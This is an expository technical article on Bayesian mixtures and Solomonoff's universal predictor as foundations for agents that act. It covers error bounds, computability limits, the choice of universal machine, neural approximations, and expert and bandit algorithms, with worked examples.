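# Universal prediction and Bayesian mixtures as a basis for agents that predict the outcomes of their own actions

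## Mixtures, prediction and action

A Bayesian mixture is a forecasting method that averages the forecasts of many candidate predictors, giving more weight to those that have forecast well. Universal prediction applies this method to very large sets of candidates, up to every predictor that a computer program can express. The approach dates to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Marcus Hutter and others later used it as the basis for a theory of agents, which act as well as forecast and so predict the results of their own choices. Much of what makes a mixture reliable when it only observes still holds when it also acts, but not all of it does, and researchers have proposed quite different designs to address the problems that result.

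### Averaging hypotheses

Suppose that data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, and that the task is to state a probability for each symbol before it appears. A hypothesis is any rule that does this on the basis of the symbols so far. The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidates that the learner takes into account. It may be infinite, provided that one can number its members. Each hypothesis $h$ has a *prior weight* $w_h > 0$, and the weights sum to one. Write $h(x)$ for the probability that $h$ gives to a whole string $x$, which is the product of its forecasts for the successive symbols. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is then

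$$\xi(x) = \sum_h w_h\, h(x).$$

The mixture's forecast for the next symbol is the ratio of two such sums, one for the string with the symbol appended and one for the string without it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also writes this forecast as a running average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. When the symbol arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights so that they again sum to one. The updated weights are called posterior weights.

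To score a forecaster one needs a loss. The *logarithmic loss* of a forecast is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the symbol that then came. A forecast of 1/2 costs 0.69 either way, and a probability of zero for something that happens costs infinitely much. Since probabilities multiply along a string, losses add, and the total loss on $x$ is simply $-\ln \xi(x)$ for the mixture and $-\ln h(x)$ for a hypothesis. The central guarantee takes two lines:

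$$\xi(x) \;\geq\; w_h\, h(x),$$

$$-\ln \xi(x) \;\leq\; -\ln h(x) + \ln(1/w_h).$$

The upper line holds because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them. This property is called *dominance*, and it means that the mixture gives every event at least the probability that any hypothesis in the class gives it, multiplied by that hypothesis's prior weight. The lower line bounds the mixture's excess loss over $h$ by a constant that holds for every string, whatever its length or source. When $h$ is the best hypothesis in hindsight, the excess is the learner's *regret*. If $h$ has a prior weight of one in a million, the excess is at most 13.8 units of loss in total.

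For example, suppose three coins have chances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of giving a 1. They have equal weights, and the data are 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Symbol | Forecast of a 1 beforehand | Loss | Weights of the three coins afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.48 | 0.04, 0.27, 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.694 | 1.18 | 0.11, 0.44, 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.51 | 0.04, 0.36, 0.60 |

The next forecast is 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.8, or 0.668 with unrounded weights. The mixture's total loss so far is 2.86, and the best coin's (0.8) is 2.28. The excess of 0.58 is below the bound of ln 3 = 1.10. This excess equals the logarithm of the best coin's posterior weight divided by its prior weight, so it reaches the bound only if that coin ends up with all the weight.

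The bound shows only that the mixture is good relative to its class, so a mixture over a poor class can still predict poorly. On the string 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the fair coin is the best of the three, so the mixture's forecasts settle on 1/2 and it loses about 0.69 per symbol forever. A forecaster who noticed the pattern would lose nothing.

### When the forecasts become true

Absolute accuracy requires an assumption about the source of the data. The usual one is a *grain of truth*, meaning that the mixture gives positive prior weight to the process that generates the data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this assumption, the mixture's forecasts of the whole future converge to the true ones with probability one. That is, given the data seen so far, the largest gap between the mixture's probability and the true probability, over all future events however remote,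 shrinks to zero.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with the puzzle of the black ravens. Nobody can inspect every raven, but if all ravens are black, the probability that a mixture with a grain of truth gives to the claim "no raven of another colour will ever appear" approaches one as observations accumulate.

This follows from the ratio of the true probability of the data so far to the mixture's probability of the same data. Dominance keeps this ratio below $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the truth, and a standard theorem on fair betting games implies that it converges to a positive limit. Each new stretch of data multiplies the ratio by the true forecast of that stretch divided by the mixture's forecast of it, so if the ratio has stopped changing, the two forecasts must agree.

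The requirement of positive weight excludes some forecasters who still learn to predict well. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* follows two forecasters who spread their weight continuously over all possible biases of a coin. Their first forecasts of heads are 0.11 and 0.89, and both approach the true chance, 0.65. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply, because a continuous spread gives no weight to the exact value 0.65. The forecasters come to predict the next flip well because their posteriors concentrate near 0.65, as a different theorem shows. But they always assign probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.65, which is certain to happen. Vovk's *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) also distinguishes forecasts over an infinite horizon from forecasts one step ahead, and studies the latter.

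The condition in the original theorem is slightly weaker than positive weight: the forecaster must not give probability zero to any event whose true probability is positive. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition is essentially necessary for this kind of convergence. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, under its Bayesian interpretation, the theorem describes only a Bayesian's own beliefs. Such a person is certain of learning the truth, but that certainty comes from the prior, and the theorem does not show that the prior is correct.

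### Adding actions

In the standard setting, an agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) use this setting in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, as does Leike, who gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors, whose observations come from its cameras, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor.

A *history* is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action, given the history. An *environment* is a rule giving the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. The *action value* is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. In environment $\nu$, after history $h$ (the letter now stands for a history), it is

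$$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h, a\Big],$$

where $t$ is the present step, $r_k$ the reward at step $k$, $\gamma_k$ a discount that makes distant rewards count for less, and $\Gamma_t$ the sum of the discounts from now on. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie there.

The hypotheses are now environments, and the mixture averages them as before, except that every probability takes the actions as given:

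$$\xi(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}),$$

with $e$ for the pair of observation and reward. An environment gains weight when it gave high probability to what followed an action. The action itself moves no weights, because no environment assigns it a probability.

Bayesian mixtures still predict well when the agent chooses actions. Veness and colleagues prove that if the true environment has prior weight $w$, then for any sequence of actions, the expected squared errors of the mixture's forecasts sum to at most $\ln(1/w)$ over all time. Because this sum is finite, the errors must approach zero. Leike uses Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to show that, for any policy the agent follows, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value also converges to the true value.

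An agent that predicts the outcomes of its own actions still faces three difficulties that a passive observer does not. The agent never observes the outcomes of the actions it did not take. The world may depend on what the agent predicts or chooses. The agent can also update on its own action either as evidence about the world or as an intervention on it, and the two can give different forecasts.

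### Outcomes of untaken actions

Leike's convergence result covers the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces (*on-policy*), but not those that other behaviour would have produced (*off-policy*).

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent assigns the better possibility a weight of 0.25. The expected reward of B is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so an agent that maximizes its next reward pulls A. It receives 0.5, as both hypotheses predicted, so the weights don't change and it pulls A forever. It never learns what B gives, though a single pull would reveal it. If B actually gives 0.9, the agent receives 0.4 less than it could on every round, even though it has a grain of truth (its mixture gives the true hypothesis positive weight) and perfectly predicts everything it sees.

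An agent can have accurate values for its own policy even when that policy is poor. It needs some reason to try actions that look inferior. It might plan far enough ahead to see the value of information, or its design might force it to experiment. Experimenting is risky, however, because the general setting can include traps from which the agent cannot recover.

### Worlds that depend on the choice

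In the standard setting, the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike acknowledges that this is often false, because real agents are part of the world and run on hardware within it. The world may then contain a copy of the agent's program, or another agent that is predicting the first agent.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reduces the problem to a choice between two options, the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. Option $a_0$ gives a certain reward of 1/2. Option $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same decision, chooses $a_0$, and 0 otherwise.

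In this problem, no agent can be deterministic, know everything that follows from the problem description (including what its own program does), and always pick the option with the higher value. If its program chooses $a_0$, which is worth 1/2, then $a_1$ is worth 1. The agent knows this, so it chooses $a_1$. If its program chooses $a_1$, then $a_1$ is worth 0, so the agent chooses $a_0$. Both cases lead to a contradiction. More computing power or a better prior would not help, because the argument already assumes that the agent has perfect knowledge.

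No agent can receive the payoff of 1, because an agent that takes $a_1$ has a program that chose $a_1$, and so gets 0. The payoff of 1 is only ever the reward of an action the agent doesn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues accordingly define rewards only for the options an agent takes, and their agents avoid the contradiction by testing each hypothesis on the rewards it promises.

The usual theory of learning from experts does define rewards for untaken options, since it measures regret against them. But no deterministic agent can achieve low regret when the offer is repeated. If the agent chooses $a_0$ in a fraction $p$ of the rounds, it earns an average of $p/2$ per round. Always taking $a_0$ would have earned 1/2, and always taking $a_1$ would, by the theory's definition, have earned $p$. The regret per round is therefore the larger of 1/2 and $p$, minus $p/2$, which is never below 1/4.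 The agent attains that minimum at $p = 1/2$, where it earns only 1/4 per round, half of what it would get by always taking $a_0$. The agent can achieve low regret if it can randomize with noise that is independent of the offers, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think that rationality should require such randomization.

They call the offer extreme and unrealistic, and chose it for its simplicity. But in ordinary games too, each player's best move depends on what the other expects, and one player may profit from proving the other's expectations wrong. This makes a grain of truth hard to guarantee for a mixture, because the true environment now contains the agent, and the hypothesis class must include that environment. One way to achieve this is with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

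### Evidence and intervention

A mixture of environments takes actions as given. One could instead train a single predictor on the whole stream of actions and observations, and let it act by sampling from its own predictions. This is a natural approach for a language model or any other sequence predictor trained on recordings of experts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show how it goes wrong in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

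One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A predictor learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert was told. The predictor's probabilities are correct as long as it only watches the expert. Before the expert opens a box, it gives each box probability 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts the prize with probability 1.

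When the predictor chooses instead of the expert, it samples a box, say box 1, and updates on that choice as if the expert had made it. The expert would open box 1 only if the prize were there, so the predictor forecasts the prize with probability 1. It would have done the same for box 2. The correct probability is 1/2, because the predictor's random choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about where the prize is.

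The remedy is to treat one's own action as an *intervention*, a change imposed on the system from outside, which tells nothing about its causes. Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the box turns out to contain. The two ways of updating are

$$\text{as evidence:}\quad P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

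$$\text{as intervention:}\quad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The intervention drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ and keeps everything the agent learns from the result. A mixture of environments already has the intervention form, so the problem rarely comes up in classical reinforcement learning. It also disappears if the observations already reveal $\theta$.

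Intervening requires knowing the causal order, as Ortega and colleagues stress, and the data alone may not be enough to establish it. If the agent chose a box first and someone then placed the prize in whichever box it had chosen, the choice would determine the prize's location, and a forecast of 1 would be correct.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer raises this problem. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds fixed its belief about what its program does. If it gives $a_0$ probability $p$, it expects $p$ from $a_1$ and 1/2 from $a_0$, so its belief is consistent with its choice only at $p = 1/2$. An agent that treats its choice as evidence reasons that whoever takes $a_1$ gets 0, and takes $a_0$ without contradiction. Conditioning on one's own action was the mistake in the boxes example, but it gives the better answer here because the action and the payoff both depend on the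 agent's program. However, an agent certain of taking $a_0$ gives $a_1$ probability zero, and Bayes' rule does not define a forecast conditional on an event of probability zero. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal account in the decision-theory literature of how to assign the conditional probabilities that such problems require.

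## Solomonoff's universal predictor

A mixture can only be as good as its hypothesis class, so Solomonoff looked for the widest class that a computer could still work with. The natural candidate is the class of all computable measures. A *measure* gives a probability to every finite string, so that the probabilities of $x0$ and $x1$ (the string $x$ followed by a 0 or a 1) add up to that of $x$. It is computable if some program calculates these probabilities to any desired accuracy. Programs are countable, so in principle one can number the computable measures, give each a positive weight and average them. The resulting mixture has a grain of truth whenever the data come from a computable source, random or not, but no computer can run the mixture itself.

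### Widening the class

The reason is a diagonal argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. In Sterkenburg's version, one takes any computable predictor, calculates its forecast at each step, and writes down a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. A program can do this, so the resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor loses at least 0.69 on every symbol. Therefore, no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. If a program could list exactly the computable measures, their mixture would be a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, so no such program exists.

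Some programs give sensible probabilities for a while and then run forever without answering. No general procedure can identify these programs in advance, so the list includes them. Solomonoff's 1964 paper already contained the main idea, and Leonid Levin made the framework rigorous around 1970.

It uses *monotone machines*, which read input bits one at a time, write output bits one at a time, and cannot erase what they have written. Feed such a machine coin flips, and let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with $x$. On some inputs the machine may print $x$ and then nothing more. That part of the probability passes to neither continuation, so

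$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \;\leq\; \nu(x).$$

A probability assignment with this property is a *semimeasure*. The semimeasures that monotone machines produce are *lower semicomputable*, meaning a program can approach each value from below. The program simulates the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds $2^{-\ell}$ whenever it finds a new input of $\ell$ bits that makes the machine print $x$. The running total never decreases, but we can't tell how far it is from the final value.

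Since any valid set of instructions counts as a machine, a program can list them all, and with them all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The universal mixture is

$$M(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$ on a fixed universal machine, one that can imitate every other machine. The programs must be self-delimiting, so that none is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of the weights at or below one. $M$ is again a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class that it averages. The mixture of computable measures does not.

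### Random programs

One can reach the same predictor without mentioning a mixture, by feeding coin flips to the universal machine $U$ itself:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$, of length $\ell(p)$, that $U$ has just finished reading when it completes $x$. A universal machine first reads a description of another machine, then simulates that machine on the remaining bits. Coin flips produce a particular $K$-bit description with probability $2^{-K}$, which gives the weights in the mixture. The two formulas may differ by a constant factor for a given machine, but Ian Wood and colleagues proved that universal mixtures and universal machines with random input yield the same class of predictors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) builds on this result.

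The bits after the description can serve as data for a deterministic program or as random numbers for a program that samples. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) uses the sampling programs to compare $M$ with ordinary statistical models. For example, a forecaster might spread prior weight evenly over coin biases between 0.1 and 0.9. A program can draw a bias from that range and then flip the coin, so $M$ includes the whole spread as a single hypothesis, and its total loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most a constant. If the true bias is uncomputable, the class does not contain the true source. Even then, the paper's result implies that $M$'s excess loss over a forecaster who knows the true bias typically grows only like half the natural logarithm of the number of flips, plus a constant. The logarithmic term is about 7 after a million flips.

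### Error bounds

Suppose that a self-delimiting program of $k$ bits prints an infinite sequence. Its prior weight is at least of order $2^{-k}$, so by dominance $M$ has a total logarithmic loss of at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant. Call the *error* at a symbol one minus the probability that the predictor gave to it. The error never exceeds the logarithmic loss, and therefore

$$\sum_n \big(1 - M(x_n \mid x_{<n})\big) \;\leq\; k \ln 2 + O(1),$$

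where $x_{<n}$ stands for the symbols before the $n$th and $O(1)$ for a constant that does not depend on the sequence. If a 100-bit program prints 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the total error is at most 69 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs. The mixture of three coins in the earlier example would lose about that much on every hundred symbols.

For random sources Solomonoff proved a corresponding bound in 1978. If a $k$-bit program computes the true measure $P$, then

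$$\mathbb{E} \sum_n \big(P(0 \mid x_{<n}) - M(0 \mid x_{<n})\big)^2 \;\leq\; \tfrac{k}{2} \ln 2 + O(1).$$

Counting the errors on both symbols doubles the right-hand side to $k \ln 2$, which is the bound $\ln(1/w)$ for a general mixture with $w = 2^{-k}$.

Both bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. A short program can print 1s for an astronomically long time and then switch to 0s, and the predictor will be almost certain of another 1 just before the switch.

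### Forecasts that exist only in the limit

A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below, but the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of both numbers rise as the program runs, so their ratio can rise or fall, and an intermediate value of the ratio is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the final one.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no algorithm can approach the forecasts from below. Sterkenburg gives a short proof by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a sequence of 1s while running the algorithm on the forecast of another 1. After enough 1s, the forecast exceeds 1/2, and the algorithm eventually confirms this. At that point we write a 0, then return to 1s until the next confirmation, and so on. The sequence is computable, so the predictor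 must learn it. But the predictor gave a 1 a probability above 1/2 before each of infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

The forecasts are only *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value but can never certify how close they are. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) identifies limit computability as the highest level of the standard computability hierarchy that an ordinary machine can approximate. If we widen the class further, to all limit computable predictors, the diagonal argument applies again at that level.

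### Patterns inside a lawless sequence

Solomonoff's bounds assume that the whole sequence has a computable source, but an agent's history may not have one. If the agent plans with an incomputable predictor, its actions may follow no computable law, even though the world responds to them by a simple rule. Online classification, in which a learner sees an input, predicts its label and then learns the true label, has the same structure. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier is simple, but any realistic distribution over films would be very complex, and the standard bound grows with the complexity of both.

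Solomonoff's predictor $M$ can fail to learn a pattern in some bits of a sequence when the other bits are arbitrary. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, as in 00 11 00 00 11. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that, for some choices of the odd-numbered bits, the probability $M$ assigns to the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

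The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence stops, not to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues show this by fixing a number $n$ and extending a string one bit at a time, each time avoiding a continuation to which $M$ gives probability greater than $2^{-n}$. They stop when neither continuation has that much. Because this procedure needs only $n$, the finished string has a short description, and $M$ gives it a probability of order $1/n^2$ or more. For large $n$, nearly all of that probability must belong to programs that print the string and then output nothing more. Joining such strings for suitable values of $n$, and then writing every bit twice, gives a sequence that obeys the repetition rule but on which $M$ fails.

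Rescaling the two forecasts so that they add up to one repairs the problem:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}.$$

Solomonoff preferred this normalized version. Most later researchers used plain $M$ for convenience because the difference seldom matters, but it matters here. Lattimore and colleagues consider any rule, meaning a program that always halts and, given the sequence so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are right, the normalized forecasts of those bits converge to 1. The proof considers programs that print the sequence up to a predicted bit and then get that bit wrong. Checking a program's output against the rule locates the first wrong bit, so each of these programs amounts to a self-delimiting description of a finite string. The share of $M$'s probability that comes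 from such descriptions tends to 0 along any infinite sequence. Normalizing makes prediction no harder to compute, because both kinds of forecast are limit computable, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also shows.

The 2011 theorem relied on an unpublished result and gave no rate. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give rates for the normalized predictor. In the table, $k$ is the length of the program for the sequence, the pattern or the classifier.

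| Bits to predict | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a computable sequence | at most $k \ln 2 + O(1)$ | at most $k \ln 2 + O(1)$ |
| Bits that a computable pattern fixes | no finite bound for some patterns | at most of order $k^4\, 4^k$ |
| Labels from a classifier with a fixed limit on running time | no finite bound for some classifiers | at most of order $k^3 \log^4 k$ |

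In the worst cases, the total error over $N$ symbols diverges slowly, growing at least as fast as $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$. This can happen even with the classifier that always answers 0, if someone chooses the inputs badly. The individual errors still shrink to zero, because the sum of their squares is finite.

The exponential bound for general patterns comes from how the proof uses dominance. Bauwens and Kuznetsov construct a semimeasure that does well on the pattern, and $M$ is at least $2^{-k}$ times that semimeasure. Under logarithmic loss, a factor of $2^{-k}$ adds only $k \ln 2$ to the loss. In this proof, it scales the error itself by $2^k$, which becomes $4^k$ when squared. They do not know whether a polynomial bound also holds for general patterns.

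A mixture avoids the divergence if its hypotheses take the inputs as given and assign probabilities only to the labels. Its total error then has a constant bound. AIXI, an agent that plans with a universal mixture of environments, relies on the same approach, since its environments take actions as given. Whether the ordinary predictor's convergence extends to patterns that fix only the probability of a bit is still an open question. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) settles it only for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle.

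### What universality justifies

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the view, which it attributes to Hutter's 2007 paper, that Solomonoff induction "essentially solves the induction problem". One can restate classification, regression and other inductive problems as sequence prediction. The universal prior keeps every computable hypothesis that fits the data and gives more weight to simpler ones, in the spirit of Occam's razor. The error bounds then hold for every computable source, so one need not tailor the hypothesis class to the problem.

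Sterkenburg accepts the theorems but denies that they provide a universal method. To make a forecast, one has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument shows how to construct a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. If no program can decide when to stop, the method cannot be carried out. Someone who accepts an incomputable ideal could just as well use the plain mixture of computable measures, which gives no probability to sequences that stop.

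He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. One can also write the universal predictors with non-uniform random input, and short programs then need not be the likely ones. The proofs that the predictors are reliable use only dominance, which holds however one writes the predictor.

The choice of universal machine is another difficulty. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so their versions of $M$ agree up to a constant factor, but that constant can be enormous. For example, suppose a machine copies its input to its output unless the input begins with a thousand 1s, in which case it simulates a standard universal machine on the remaining bits. This machine is universal, so every theorem above applies to it. But when its input is random, it almost always behaves like a fair coin. If the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., its predictor will give each next symbol a probability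 of about 1/2 for more than a thousand symbols. Young notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

Hutter's side can reply that on data from a computable source, the predictors of all universal machines converge to the true forecasts with probability one, and so to each other. Sterkenburg points to a dilemma that Sven Neth raised in 2023, in which anyone who answers the computability objection by switching to computable approximations loses this reply, because two approximations need not converge to each other. Also, any computable predictor counts as a finite approximation to $M$ for some choice of machine, so the advice to approximate $M$ doesn't exclude any computable predictor.

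Hutter's claim is therefore strongest for an ideal reasoner with unlimited data in a computable world. With limited data, the choice of machine matters in the same way as the choice of prior in ordinary Bayesian statistics, and universality gives no reason to prefer one machine to another.

### Neural networks as approximations

Training a neural network is one way to approximate the predictor. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random according to prior weights, the forecasts that minimize expected logarithmic loss are those of the Bayesian mixture with these weights. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) by training networks on the output of random programs.

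Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions in which every string of instructions is valid. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. With these limits, a computer can sample from an approximation of $M$, which approaches the ideal predictor as the limits are relaxed. They trained five types of network in three sizes, including Transformers (the type behind large language models) and LSTMs (an older type that carries a memory from symbol to symbol). For comparison, they also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, and on random sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones.

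The random sources provide the clearest test, because an efficient algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for them. The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. No exact optimum is available for the random programs, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence. All the networks did better than this limit, but it is loose, so the result doesn't show how close they came to the ideal. Transformers trained only on random programs also transferred a little of what they had learned to the algorithmic tasks.

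The networks were trained only on sequences of up to 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, Transformers failed, while LSTMs performed best on the random sources. A true universal predictor would have improved with the additional data.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what remains of the error bounds when training comes close to the mixture without reaching it. Their paper is theoretical. They suppose that the network's expected logarithmic loss over whole sequences exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits. For a source with prior weight $w$, the expected sum of squared errors is then at most

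$$1.1 \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The sum is still finite, but the second term can be huge. With $w = 2^{-30}$, the exact mixture's sum is at most 21, while the upper bound for a network that falls short by a thousandth of a bit is about 1.2 million.

Li and Teng show that errors of this order can occur. Suppose the mixture gives a tiny probability $q$ to a string that some source is certain to print, and the forecasts for the next $\eta/q$ symbols along that source's sequence are replaced with 1/2 each. This adds at most $\eta$ bits of loss on average over the mixture, because the string rarely appears. On this source, however, each new forecast has a squared error of 1/2. For the universal mixture, the total squared error from these forecasts reaches the order of $\eta\, 2^{K}$ for infinitely many sources, where $K$ is the length of the source's shortest program.

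The approximation adds squared error only of order $\eta$ if we instead average over sources according to their prior weights. A network can therefore have a small average error and still predict a rare source badly. A network trained on finitely many sequences can also have infinite expected loss if it gives probability zero to something absent from its training data.

Li and Teng also cover the cases in between, where the network meets sources at different frequencies than in training. If no source becomes more than $C$ times as likely as it was in training, the average sum of squared errors due to the shift and the approximation is of order $\log C + C\eta$. They take this as a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks. For a network that also acts, $C$ depends partly on its own behaviour, because its actions can lead to situations that were rare in the training data.

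## Weighted experts, and experts in worlds that react

Solomonoff widened the hypothesis class to include every computable source of data. *Prediction with expert advice* drops the assumption that any hypothesis is true. The hypotheses, called experts, may be crude rules of thumb, and the data may come from an opponent who wants the learner to fail. The learner only tries to keep its total loss close to that of the expert that turns out best. The Bayesian mixture already does this for logarithmic loss, because on every string it loses at most $\ln(1/w)$ more than an expert with prior weight $w$. Expert algorithms give similar guarantees for other loss functions, so they can also be used to make decisions.

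### Exponential weights

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed weighted voting in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991), for a learner who believes that some member of a pool of predictors will do well but does not know which. Vovk generalized the method to other losses, and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire adapted it to choosing among arbitrary options. With $N$ experts and losses between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

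1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an expert with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. Observe the loss $\ell_i$ of every expert $i$ in that round.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, where $\eta > 0$ is the *learning rate*, and go back to step 2.

If the experts state probabilities, the learner can average their forecasts instead of drawing one. Under logarithmic loss, an expert that gave probability $p_i$ to the outcome has loss $-\ln p_i$, so step 4 multiplies its weight by $p_i^{\eta}$. With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and the averaged forecast is the Bayesian mixture. (In a betting market, a trader's wealth takes the place of the weight.)

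The regret bound comes from tracking the sum of the weights over $T$ rounds. The sum starts at $N$ and ends no lower than the best expert's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that expert's total loss. In a round where the learner's expected loss is $\bar\ell$, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that the sum shrinks to at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell + \eta^2/8}$ times its previous value. If $L$ is the learner's total expected loss, then

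$$e^{-\eta L^*} \leq N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L - L^* \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best choice is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives

$$L - L^* \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.047 and the regret is at most 118, or 0.012 per round. With 256 experts, the regret is at most 167.

No algorithm can do much better in general. If the losses of the 16 experts are independent coin flips, every learner has an expected loss of 5,000, but the luckiest expert will lose about 88 less.

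The learning rate has to be small because bounded losses are not log-probabilities. Suppose two experts take turns being wrong, each losing 1 every second round. With $\eta = 1$, the learner loses 0.5 in the first round, shifts its weights towards the expert that was right, and loses 0.73 in the next round, when that expert is wrong. After 10,000 rounds its regret is about 1,155, compared with about 29 at the tuned rate of 0.024.

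Whether the excess loss grows with $\sqrt{T}$ also depends on the loss function. For squared error, Vovk's algorithm has an excess loss of at most $\tfrac12 \ln N$, or 1.4 for 16 experts, however long the game lasts. *Averaging Expert Predictions* (1999) notes that this bound is essentially optimal, and that only weaker bounds are possible for absolute error.

The random draw in step 2 also matters. The opponent may know all the weights, but if it also knew which expert the learner would follow, it could make that expert lose every time. The Simplified Adversarial Offer makes the agent's choice lose in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues do not accept low regret as a standard of rationality.

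### Seeing only the chosen action

Step 3 assumes that the learner sees the loss of every expert, but an agent normally sees only the result of what it did, which is called *bandit feedback*. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) studies a gambler who chooses among slot machines, and makes no statistical assumptions about the payouts.

The learner can estimate the missing losses by *importance weighting*, which divides an observed loss by the probability of having observed it. Suppose the learner takes an action with probability 0.1 and sees a loss of 0.6. It records a loss of 6 for that action, and 0 whenever it takes another action. On average it records 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6, the true loss. But the estimates are noisy. If the probability had been 0.001, the learner would have recorded 600. Bandit algorithms therefore often pick an action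 uniformly at random in a small share of the rounds, so that no probability gets too close to zero. This forced exploration also helps the agent that never pulled lever B in the earlier example, since it would sooner or later pull B and see the 0.9.

In Auer and colleagues' algorithm Exp4, the experts are distinct from the actions, and each expert gives a probability to every action. Exp4 averages these probabilities using the experts' weights, mixes in some uniform exploration and draws an action from the resulting distribution. It then divides the observed loss by the probability with which it drew that action. Each expert's loss in step 4 is this quotient multiplied by the probability that the expert had given to the action.

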